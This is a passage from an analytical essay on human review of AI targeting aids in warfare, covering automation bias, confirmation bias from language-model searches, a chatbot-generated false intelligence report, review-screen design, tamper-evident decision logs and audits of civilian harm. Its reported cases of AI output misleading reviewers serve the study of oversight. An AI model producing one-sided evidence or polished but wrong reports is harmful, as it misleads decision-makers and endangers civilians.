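Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, came to trust it, and eventually found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is a second-hand account of one man's experience, and most of the targets he accepted may have been correct. The aid's record might even have justified his growing trust. But a reviewer who has stopped checking no longer learns when the aid starts making more mistakes.

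Better software can reduce errors even when reviewers pay less attention. If the district's aid had a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it would flag 99 civilians along with the 900 fighters. A careless reviewer who rejected only 20 per cent of those civilians would leave 79 on the list, whereas the careful reviewer of the original list left 990. Better software with a worse reviewer is much safer in this example, so automation bias isn't a reason to prefer an inaccurate aid. Automation bias is most dangerous when people trust an aid because of its past accuracy and its accuracy then drops, perhaps because the front line has moved or headquarters has lowered the threshold.

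The loss of skill takes longer to appear. An analyst who has never built a target file without software may not notice what is missing from one. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's command for modernising its forces, told Defense One (2026) that people who use AI more will use their brains differently and must remain able to critique what it shows them. The outlet found little evidence that the Pentagon was acting to protect this ability.

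### Why a reviewer repeats the machine's errors

Even an attentive reviewer may approve many of the 4,950 civilians the aid flagged. It flagged them because their records resembled fighters' records, and they will look suspicious to a person who reads the same records.

Suppose that 990 of them are on the list because of faults that anyone can see in the file. Perhaps the software has merged two people with the same name, or a date of birth shows that the suspect is six years old. The other 3,960 have accurate but misleading records. They include a rescue worker who makes calls at night and a man who often phones his brother in an armed group. A careful reviewer removes all 990 people with faulty records and none of the others, a rejection rate of 20 per cent.

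More time with the same file won't help, because the phone calls really happened. The reviewer needs evidence the aid didn't use, such as a civil defence roster or recent footage of the man at work. In this example, if such evidence exposes three-quarters of the 3,960 misleading cases as well, the rejection rate rises to 80 per cent and precision rises from 18 to 46 per cent.

Seeing the machine's score before the evidence makes this worse. Someone who first sees a score of 0.93 beside a man's name looks for reasons behind it in his phone record, and a record with hundreds of calls nearly always contains some. Without the score, the same reader might notice a busy man with many relatives. The cadets had the advantage of answering before they saw the advice.

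In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) are more hopeful about human reviewers. They argue that soldiers with good character, experience and trained intuition can use a system responsibly without understanding how it works. In their example, software flags an unarmed man as a threat for reasons nobody can reconstruct. A person watches the video, sees that the man has no weapon, and prevents the mistake.

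This works because the video shows whether the man is holding a rifle. If software had marked him because of his phone contacts, his empty hands would be much weaker evidence of a mistake, since a member of an armed group doesn't always carry a rifle. Wood and Rebera also treat judgment as a finite resource, which it is in this district, where an officer who can think carefully about 20 cases a day will need some other way to deal with the remaining 5,830.

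### Language models and confirming evidence

Reviewers can also ask a language model for more information, but if they frame the question badly, they may get a lot of evidence with little reason to believe it. Andrew Moore, who founded the startup Lovelace AI, has given an example of this. Centcom hired him in 2023 as its first adviser on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM hires former Google Cloud exec as first-ever AI, robotics advisor* (2023).

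In an interview published in November 2026, Moore imagined someone in the military who suspects a house in a civilian area. A black pickup is parked nearby, and he thinks it may be connected to military activity. He asks an AI system for evidence that supports this idea instead of testing it. Within seconds he might have 15,000 items that seem to confirm his suspicion, and the house could still be the wrong target. This version comes from *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی*, an article by Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state-run outlet that is openly hostile to the US military, so the details may differ from what Moore said in English.

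The user in this example asked for supporting evidence, and the system returned it and left out the rest. It didn't need to invent anything. Psychologists call the human part of this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. An analyst searching a filing cabinet has the same tendency but tires after 20 documents, while the software can search millions of records and arrange the results in an orderly report.

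The Iranian article adds that many of the 15,000 items may come from one original source, or from inferences that depend on each other. Suppose one house in 100 on a street is in military use, and an informant's report is four times as likely to name such a house as a civilian one. After one report, the chance that the named house is in military use is about 4 per cent. If a database copies the report, three analysts summarise it and a language model finds 5,000 passages based on those summaries, the chance is still about 4 per cent. If three informants independently named the same house, the chance would be about 39 per cent.

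In a large city, a black pickup will have stopped near almost every house at some point. If the same request about a randomly chosen house would return 14,000 items, 15,000 is barely unusual. The user in Moore's example can't make this comparison because he asked about only one house and only for evidence on one side.

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. It falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began to prepare a response. Thorne, in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, summarises what their anonymous sources said about the report's origin. A special operations analyst had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the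 ship, using both public and classified material. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

By the time an official looked more closely and found the mistake, personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air. The case differs from Moore's example because the published accounts don't show that the analyst set out to confirm a suspicion. But the case shows why later readers may miss such an error. They received a document in a familiar format and had reason to assume an analyst had weighed the sources.

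Fluent writing makes a machine's mistakes harder to catch for anyone without specialist knowledge. Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, reports an experiment in which non-specialists couldn't tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong answers to physics questions from real expertise. A commander who isn't an expert on nuclear components is in much the same position when reading a polished report about a ship's cargo. Sources told CNN that errors of this kind are not uncommon in the intelligence community, and that pressure to produce reports faster makes them more likely.

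## Designing the screen and the procedure for a real review

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled military decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval helps only if the reviewer has a fair chance of noticing the software's errors, which depends partly on what the screen shows first and partly on how much time and freedom the reviewer has to disagree.

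### A bad screen for a crowded street

Suppose an aid recommends number 27, a four-storey building in a street six metres wide. The reviewer sees a map with the building outlined in yellow, the label "command post" and a score of 0.94. Below these are an undated satellite image, the text "12 supporting reports", and a paragraph-long explanation, generated by a language model, of why the building is a command post. The reviewer can approve the target with a large green button or reject it with a smaller grey one, but must pick one of nine reasons from a menu before rejecting it. The next target then loads automatically, and a counter in the corner compares today's total with yesterday's.

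The yellow outline on this screen comes from Maven, whose map outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. Everything on the screen could be true, but the reviewer can't tell how old the image is or whether the 12 reports repeat each other. Refusing also takes more work than approving, so a conscientious officer with 20 seconds would probably approve.

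### Dated images, then the reviewer's own opinion

A better screen first shows two dated images of the building, the one behind the existing record and the newest available, while hiding the label and score. This step addresses outdated records, the kind of error that put the Minab school on a target list. The New York Times reported that the imagery for that strike was seven years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that reviewers who didn't compare current images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison. Comparing the images might take five minutes if a recent one exists, and a day or more if a satellite or drone still has to take one.

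The screen also has to show the date of the newest evidence about how people use the building. A "last reviewed" date can be misleading. Analysts looked at the Minab site several more times after 2019 without updating the targeting database, according to press accounts that 25 senators cited in a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). A "last reviewed" date would therefore have looked reassuringly recent.

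Even a clear warning can fail if senior people are allowed to ignore it. Before the war, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, according to CNN reporting that Cohen recalls in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They notified officials that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted" (quoted by Common Dreams). This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, in which some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence and it didn't. The warnings may have appeared in a different system, or to different people.

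A stricter design would remove a target from the list once its evidence passes a set age, and restore it only after someone has confirmed its current use. If the evidence for 400 of 1,000 targets had expired and each took half an hour to confirm, the work would take 200 hours, or one ten-hour day for 20 analysts. The age limit should vary with the type of target, because an office can be turned into a shelter in an afternoon, whereas a bridge keeps the same use for decades. Staff will soon stop reading the warnings if almost every record carries one.

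After comparing the images, the reviewer writes a sentence about what they think the building is. The screen shows the recommendation only after that, so that the score does not influence how they read the images.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to slow people down before they accept an AI's advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by swapping an ingredient, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the advice, or click to request it. The participants who were slowed down followed wrong advice less often, though they still followed some of it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, so a force that chooses screens by user preference may end up with one that leads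 operators to follow wrong advice more often.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar test in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's advice took no longer, but they agreed with it less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right.

A reviewer will also guess that any building in the queue is there because the aid flagged it. Airport security managers face the reverse problem because real weapons are rare, so they insert fake ones into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. A targeting staff could insert buildings it knows are civilian to learn how often reviewers catch a mistake. If one case in five were a test, the workload would rise by a quarter. The software would have to make it impossible for a test building to reach a strike list, perhaps by using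 archived images of another city.

### Taking the recommendation apart

When the recommendation appears, the screen should list detections, inferences and assumptions separately, because the label "command post" doesn't distinguish between them. For number 27, the detection is two antennas on the roof. The inference is that a fighter sleeps there, based on his phone being within 60 metres of the building on 11 nights. The assumptions are that he still has the phone and that he was in this building rather than one of the five others inside that radius. If no evidence favours any of the six buildings, the chance that the phone was in number 27 is one in six.

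The separation is meant to keep a guess made at one step from being treated as fact at the next. In the Minab case, officials said that confidence in the military classification stayed high through every human review, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis, already requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. The argument for doing the same on a targeting screen rests on how past errors spread, because experiments on this exact layout are lacking. Reading three statements instead of one label takes perhaps two minutes. Developers have more work to do, because the software has to keep the three statements separate at every stage.

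The screen should replace a score of 0.94 with a test result from similar conditions, such as "In damaged streets of this density, 129 of 212 recommended buildings were in military use." That is 61 per cent, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The figure applies to number 27 only if military buildings are about as common in this street as in the test, so the screen should also state how common they were in the test. If nobody has tested the aid in such streets, "untested here" is more useful than any number. The combat-identification experiment by Wang and colleagues supports showing a tested figure. Reading the figure takes a minute, and most of the cost is in the testing programme needed to produce it.

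The 12 supporting reports may have only two origins. Software can group them by origin if each report carries a code for the original recording, image or informant. The code can leave out an informant's name to protect them. For number 27, the groups might be one informant from 14 months ago and one phone. Grouping prevents the reviewer from counting copies as confirmation. It can also save time, because reading two originals takes about three minutes, less than reading 12 summaries. It will miss some links, such as an informant repeating a rumour that began with the phone data.

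### Looking for reasons to refuse

The aid should search for signs of civilian use as thoroughly as it searches for signs of military use, and the screen should give both results equal space. The screen should also list what the aid searched for and did not find. Nine hours of video without a guard at the door is weak evidence against a command post, but the reviewer should know about it. These measures address confirmation bias, which Andrew Moore's story of the black pickup illustrated. Five minutes is a reasonable time to allow for the review.

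An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, proposes using AI as a "live red team" that continually tests recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It also warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. An AI red team can create the same problem. If it uses the same outdated database as the recognition aid, it will not flag a school listed as a barracks.

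The screen should next show the results from the no-strike list and public maps. If the list has no entry for the building, the screen should show that none was found and give the date of the list. On a map that only outlines protected places in blue, a school missing from the list looks like any other building, and the reviewer may take the absence of blue as clearance. The screen should then show what public sources record at the address. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the Minab school had its own website. Software can run the search in seconds, and a person needs about three minutes to judge the results.

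Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that mixing public data with secret intelligence gives an adversary a way to corrupt the analysis. An armed group could register its depot as a clinic, or plant posts that make a rival's clinic look like a depot. Staff can reduce the damage by following two rules. First, a public entry that suggests civilian use should trigger a check, but the lack of an entry should not count as evidence. A false clinic entry would then cause the force some delay. Second, posts that suggest military use should need the same independent confirmation as an informant's report.

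Finally, the reviewer needs a third button, "not enough information", as large as the other two. With only "approve" and "reject", rejecting number 27 feels like a claim that it is civilian, which few reviewers could prove. The law doesn't require that proof, since a building that is normally civilian keeps its protection when doubt remains. The button should open a short form for recording what is missing and who will look for it. The target stays off the list until the answer arrives. Otherwise, the force might attack it because the deadline passed without a reply.

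### The same building on a better screen

The reviewer of number 27 would see the following, in this order. The contents are invented and the minutes are rough guesses.

| Step | What appears | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 14 months ago: a van and two roof antennas. Yesterday: washing on two balconies and a queue at the street door | 5 |
| Own opinion | The reviewer writes "probably homes, ground floor unclear" | 1 |
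| Recommendation | Antennas detected; a fighter's presence inferred from a phone; the right building assumed | 2 |
| Test record | 129 of 212 correct in similar streets; no tests since the bombing began | 1 |
| Sources | 12 reports from two origins | 3 |
| Evidence against | Bread deliveries on six of the last seven mornings; no guards in nine hours of video | 5 |
| Lists and maps | No entry on the no-strike list, last updated in January; a charity's website lists a kitchen at this address | 3 |

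After 20 minutes the reviewer chooses "not enough information" and asks who lives on the upper floors and which building the phone is in. The aid may be right that a fighter sleeps there, but the reviewer now knows that the claim depends on one phone and that people queue for food at the door. Even if later evidence confirms the fighter's presence, the commander still has to weigh the risk to the people in the queue.

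### Explanations and their effect on acceptance

Unlike the better screen, the bad one included a paragraph explaining the recommendation. Engineers have developed several kinds of explanation for machine outputs. A feature list ranks the inputs that raised the score most, and a heat map colours the pixels that most influenced a detector. Other methods show the most similar cases from the training data. A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the result, for example that the score for number 27 would drop from 0.94 to 0.30 without the phone data. A language model can also write a rationale in prose, but it may do so after the score has been calculated, and the rationale may not match the calculation.

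An explanation can describe the model accurately and still mislead a reviewer. If a detector labels a rooftop water tank as a rocket launcher, the heat map may highlight a long metal cylinder. The detector responded to the cylinder, and launchers have long metal cylinders, so the reviewer may feel that they have checked the label when they have only learned why the detector mislabeled the tank.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues measured how an AI adviser's explanations affect people's decisions in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021). More than 1,600 people either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were, getting 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the test questions right. People working with the AI did better than either did alone. Adding explanations to the AI's stated confidence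 brought no further improvement, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

A likely reason is that checking an explanation often takes as much work as solving the problem, while accepting it takes none. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), with 731 people who looked for the exit of a maze. How much they over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn. In a difficult maze, people over-relied on the AI less when the explanation made its answer easy to check.

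More recent work on language models supports both findings. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave its sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

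None of these participants was reviewing a target, and a wrong answer had little consequence for them. Still, the results favour explanations that direct the reviewer to a quick check against outside information. Unlike a fluent paragraph, the counterfactual for number 27 does this by identifying the phone as the first thing to check. Military Times reports that the language model in Maven drafted legal justifications for strikes. If that is accurate, a military lawyer may start from a finished argument for approval. It would be safer to show the lawyer the evidence before any draft, and to include the case against the strike at similar length.

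### A second reviewer, fewer cases and freedom to refuse

For number 27, a second reviewer could get the images and public sources but no phone data, and wouldn't see the first reviewer's answer. If each reviewer catches 60 of every 100 wrong targets, 16 could get past both if their misses are unrelated, compared with 40 if they miss the same ones. But if each reviewer also stops 5 per cent of real targets by mistake and either can stop a strike, the force loses nearly 10 per cent of its real targets.

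The second review might take ten minutes, and it should happen even if the first reviewer doesn't ask for it. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists who recorded their own findings first were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They may have felt less need for one because they had already committed to a view.

Allowing 20 minutes for each case limits a reviewer to three an hour, or 24 in an eight-hour shift. With the second review included, 1,000 targets would need about 63 people for one shift. The limit prevents a superior from demanding 100 decisions an hour, but it doesn't ensure careful review, since a bored reviewer can simply wait out the time. The force has to decide in advance what happens to targets beyond the staff's capacity. Those targets should wait, because otherwise commanders will be tempted to use untrained reviewers. Not every case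 needs the full 20 minutes, and a radar station on an empty hill can be reviewed much faster than a flat above a bakery.

Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without harming their careers. The evidence for this is testimony from officers in Gaza, who described pressure for more targets, and from CNN's sources, who said that senior commanders themselves set aside the warnings about Iran. A force can remove some of the pressure by leaving approval rates out of performance reports and taking the counter off the screen. Reviewers make mistakes too, so a refusal can't be final, but anyone who overrules it should have to give their name, a reason and evidence that the reviewer lacked. These rules add little time to a case, but reviewers will refuse some real targets that a bolder reviewer would have approved.

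### The checks added to Maven after Minab

The American system reportedly now uses some of these ideas. Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to it after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff get more open-source information about civilian activity nearby, and the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike are stricter.

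Officials say Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself. It also can't correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases. Even if it catches an error in one target file, the wrong entry stays in the database and can return in the next list unless the responsible agency fixes it. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. It isn't public whether the new checks can search those two. If they can't, another note like the analyst's from 2019 could also go unread.

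The only reported result comes from one unnamed person, who said the new functions had already identified some anomalies, according to Zee News, citing Bloomberg. That could be true of a very good tool or a poor one. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 100 mistakes, and the tool flags 70 of them along with 180 correct targets. Staff then have 250 flags to check, of which 28 per cent are real mistakes. At half an hour each, the checks take 125 hours and remove most of the errors. The person's statement would also be true of a tool that flagged only seven of the 100 mistakes. With either tool, reviewers may look less carefully at the targets it didn't flag.

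To judge the checks, an outsider would need to know how many targets they have examined, how many of their flags were right and how many known mistakes they missed. It would also help to know who may dismiss a flag. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has cut its civilian-harm staff and developed an AI assistant to speed up their work. If fewer people are left to follow up the flags, better detection of anomalies may change few decisions.

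### Does a slower review cost lives?

Commanders can reply that delay kills people too. A launcher that survives another hour may fire on a town, and soldiers under fire can't wait 30 minutes for two reviewers. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, and warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

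For planned strikes, the figure of 86 seconds per target is misleading because it divides one day by 1,000 targets, as if one person made every decision in turn after the war had begun. If 50 teams shared the work, each would have 72 minutes per target, and they could start before the first day. The senators' letter says that the administration spent weeks planning the war on Iran. The New Indian Express, citing officials in Bloomberg's report, says that the collapse of negotiations left only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Both may be true of different stages, and even a few days are enough to compare each target with a recent image if the force assigns enough analysts.

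Delay makes the opening attack of a planned campaign less effective, because it gives the enemy time to disperse. That is a reason to review ships, mobile launchers and commanders first, but a poor reason to attack an unverified building, which cannot move. If 50 of 1,000 targets wait for a new image, the force can still attack the other 950 on schedule.

The objection has more force when a target may disappear but isn't about to attack anyone, such as an enemy commander who is expected to leave a house tonight. Suppose an aid recommends 100 such targets and 60 are real. A review catches 24 of the 40 mistakes, wrongly stops 5 per cent of the real targets, and takes long enough for a tenth of the remaining real targets to escape. The force loses about nine real targets and avoids 24 wrong strikes. With an aid that is right 95 times in 100, the same review loses about 14 real targets and avoids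 three wrong strikes. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the escaped targets are and how many people live around the wrong ones. A commander who doesn't know the aid's precision in similar streets can't make this comparison.

Troops under fire can often see where the shots are coming from, which gives them evidence that no aid supplied. Much of the 20-minute review would be pointless for them, and the law requires only what is feasible. A shorter screen could still show the newest image with its date, any protected sites nearby, and the people sensors have detected in and around the building. Staff can prepare most of this for a whole district before a patrol enters it. The officer can also consider smoke, a smaller weapon or withdrawal, any of which may protect the soldiers without a strike on the building.

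Without a clear limit, the emergency procedure will become the normal one. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". If speed alone justifies the emergency procedure, a staff can treat almost any target as urgent. A narrower rule would reserve the short screen for cases in which people are under attack or an attack on them is imminent, and require a named officer to declare the emergency. Under that rule, the ground commander in Barisha would have had to state what threat the van posed beyond driving at night near a raid.

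## Decision logs and audits

Seven years after the strike in Barisha, the public still doesn't know what evidence the ground commander had about the van or how long anyone watched it. The US military may have notes on this, or may never have made any. A force that wants to learn from such a strike or defend it has to create the record at the time, because developers will later have replaced the software and witnesses will remember the decision in light of how it turned out.

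A decision log records, at the time, what the aid recommended and on what data, what the reviewer saw, and what people decided and why. An audit trail links the log to the original images, reports and software so that someone else can reconstruct the decision from source data to outcome. An explanation gives reasons for an output or a decision, but its author may write it months later and get it wrong. Accountability requires someone with authority to examine what happened and act on it, for example by compensating a family or prosecuting an officer. Logs do not ensure accountability, because nobody may read them, and a force can also punish an officer on witness testimony alone.

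### One complete entry

The following is a possible log entry for the invented building at number 27, which an aid recommended as a command post and a reviewer put on hold after 20 minutes.

| Field | Entry for number 27 | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and reviewer | Case 4127, reviewer R-16, 6 May, 09:12 to 09:32 | Who decided, and how many other cases they had that day |
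| Source records and dates | Satellite image and informant's report, both from March last year; drone image, 5 May; phone locations on 11 nights, 20 April to 3 May | Whether the evidence was current, and how many origins it had |
| Model version | Building model 3.2, installed 28 April, not tested since the bombing began | Whether the same software gives the same result |
| Score and threshold | 0.94; threshold 0.90, lowered from 0.95 on 2 May by the operations chief | Why the building reached a reviewer at all |
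| Display | Saved copies of all seven screens, in order | What the reviewer could have known |
| Time spent | 20 minutes, of which 5 on the images | Whether there was time for the checks |
| First opinion | "Probably homes, ground floor unclear" | Whether the recommendation changed the reviewer's mind |
| Decision and reasons | Not enough information: one phone, six possible buildings, people queuing for food | Whether the reasons fit the evidence |
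| Refusals and overrides | Second reviewer also declined; nobody overruled them | Whether anyone put a refused target back on the list |
| Follow-up | Locate the phone and find out who lives upstairs; officer C-4, due 8 May | Whether the question got an answer |
| Outcome (added 9 May) | Phone was in number 31; number 27 removed from the list; database owner corrected the listing | Whether the aid was right, and whether the error can return |

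The threshold field shows that number 27 reached a reviewer only because the operations chief had ordered the threshold lowered from 0.95. Nobody could have learned this from examining the building. If 300 of that week's 1,000 cases scored between 0.90 and 0.95, an auditor can calculate how much work and how many mistakes the order added.

The follow-up field lists a person and a date because a correct observation is useless if it is recorded in the wrong place, as the analyst's note about the Minab school was. The case should stay open until the owner of the main database has answered.

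Auditors can identify rushed reviews from the time spent on them, but they can't confirm from it that a review was careful. The reasons recorded in the log need similar caution. If 400 entries contain the same sentence, the reviewers were probably pasting it.

A log that keeps only approved strikes would omit the recommendations that reviewers rejected. Auditors could not then tell how often reviewers disagreed with the aid, or whether a superior had overruled a reviewer's refusal.

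The software can fill in most of the fields, so the reviewer has to type only an opinion, a decision and the reasons, which might take two minutes. Storage is also cheap. If each case included 10 gigabytes of images and video, 13,500 cases would need 135 terabytes, which would fit on seven large hard drives, not counting backups.

### Making later changes visible

After a bad strike, somebody may be tempted to change "20 seconds" to "20 minutes" in a decision log. Engineers can make such a change detectable with a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash from a file of any length. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash.

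Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry 501 = H(text of entry 501 + hash of entry 500)

H stands for the hashing method. If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501. They could then use a computer to recalculate entry 501 and every later entry in seconds, so that the whole chain matches again.

The unit therefore sends the latest hash to an office outside its control, such as an inspector general's, perhaps once an hour. If someone later rewrites the chain, its hash will no longer match the office's copy. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to details of the targets, but someone could guess a short, predictable entry and test the guess, so the software should add a random string to each entry. With hourly copies, if a strike goes wrong at 14:10 and the next hash is sent at 15:00, the unit still has 50 minutes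 to rewrite the entry without trace.

A chain of hashes can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If a reviewer types "compared with recent image" without opening the image, the entry still passes the hash check. Auditors can test such claims against records the reviewer doesn't control, like the image server's log of who opened which file.

A hash chain can't show that every decision was logged. If staff agree on a target by telephone and never open a case, the hashes show no gap. Auditors have to compare the log with other records, such as flight orders and counts of bombs used. If aircraft attacked 1,000 targets and the log contains 962 approvals, auditors need to account for the difference of 38. This comparison won't reveal missing refusals, because refused targets aren't attacked.

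### Checks before an attack and replay after one

The quickest audit takes seconds and happens before the strike. Software checks that the newest image is within the age limit, that the threshold is the one the commander authorised, that the evidence comes from at least two independent sources and that a second reviewer has responded. If anything is missing, the target stays off the list. This catches missing evidence, but it cannot detect when complete evidence is wrong. The check also needs a record of who may override it and who has done so, because senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Iran war.

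After an incident, investigators can replay the decision by loading the same model version, data and threshold and checking whether the aid produces the same recommendation. They can then change one thing at a time, for example by leaving out the phone data. If number 27 still passes the threshold when yesterday's image replaces the old one, a newer image alone would not have stopped the aid from sending it to the reviewer.

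Replay only works if the force has kept the old model and the data it used. A contractor who updates the software every week may have deleted the version in use at the time. Even if the force has kept a language model, replay may not reproduce its original answer, because these models usually choose words partly at random. The log therefore has to include the question and the answer that the reviewer read.

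A replay can also reproduce the original mistake. If investigators of the Minab strike had used only the records the planners had consulted, they too would have identified the target as a naval building. They had to search the databases the planners had not used.

Investigators who know that children died will find it hard to judge what the officer who approved the target should have noticed. One remedy is to remove the outcome from the case file, mix the file with nine ordinary ones and give all ten to reviewers who don't know the case. If seven out of ten reviewers approve the target, the evidence or the procedure probably needs more attention than the officer does. If only one approves it, the officer's conduct looks much worse.

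### Sampling across many decisions

Auditors can estimate how often a force makes mistakes, including those that never reach the press, by reviewing a random sample of cases. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Auditors would not need to re-examine every strike. Reviewing 300 files at four hours each would take 1,200 hours, or five weeks for six people.

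Suppose the auditors find no mistakes in the 300. The rule of three gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases examined

If an audit of 300 randomly chosen strikes finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent (3 ÷ 300). At that rate, the chance of drawing 300 correct strikes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. So a clean sample of 300 can't rule out 135 mistaken strikes among 13,500. It would rule out a rate of 10 per cent, which no one outside the military can now do for Iran.

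The rule assumes that auditors recognise every mistake they see. If they notice only 60 per cent, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.7 per cent. This limit also applies only to the list as a whole. If one strike in ten hit a residential building, the sample contains about 30 such strikes, and finding no mistakes among them is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 10 per cent for that group. A force should therefore draw extra cases from the places where a mistake would do most harm. It should also sample refusals to estimate how many real targets the reviews wrongly rejected.

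Exercises avoid the problem of not knowing whether a target is valid, because organisers can plant false ones, such as a school that an old record lists as a barracks. They can then follow each one from the database to the commander's approval. If staff catch 40 of 50 false targets, the catch rate is 80 per cent, with a plausible range of about 66 to 90 per cent.

That rate can be used to estimate how many mistakes reviewers missed in real operations. If they removed 80 civilian buildings from a real list, and they catch 80 per cent of such mistakes, the list originally held about 100 and about 20 got through. Across the plausible range of catch rates, between 9 and 41 got through. These estimates are too low if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if reviewers work more carefully because they know it is an exercise.

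### When nobody knows who was killed

Each of these audits depends on establishing whether the target was what the staff believed it was. Without that information, auditors cannot tell whether a pre-attack check rejects the right targets. A replay can show how an officer reached a decision, but not whether the man in the targeted house was a fighter.

Missing facts are the most serious problem in auditing a sample of strikes. Suppose auditors examine 300 strikes, establish the truth in 120 and find six mistakes among those. The error rate is 5 per cent for the resolved strikes, but for all 300 it could be anywhere from 2 per cent, if every unresolved strike was correct, to 62 per cent, if every one was a mistake. Auditors can't assume that the unresolved strikes resemble the resolved ones, because the places investigators can't reach may also be those where the original intelligence was poor.

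US Africa Command (Africom) confirmed strikes near Jamaame, in southern Somalia, on 14 and 15 November 2025. Al Jazeera reports that a Guardian investigation based on photographs, video, X-rays of shrapnel wounds and witnesses found that 12 civilians died, eight of them children. Africom assessed the reports but did not accept a link to its strikes, because the information fell short of a "preponderance of evidence", the standard for judging a link more likely than not. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, the command didn't specify whether it had interviewed survivors or hospital staff. A UN-led monitoring network also counted 12 civilian deaths, but its count covered the following three days and included ground fighting as well as air strikes, so it can't establish who killed whom.

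Such a standard may be reasonable for deciding a single claim, but it produces misleading totals. If ten reports each have a 40 per cent chance of being true, none meets it and the official count is zero, although the expected number of true reports is four.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Outsiders can still learn something without logs. In November 2026 Airwars, a London-based group that records civilian harm, published Shabibi's analysis of Somalia. Maven's detectors arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Airwars had tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so it could compare the two years before the detectors arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the findings and gives the counts needed to calculate deaths per strike.

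| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, but that part of the change is less certain. If "1 in 7" and "1 in 5" mean roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 32 of 153, the difference is seven percentage points with a margin of error of about 11, so it could be due to chance.

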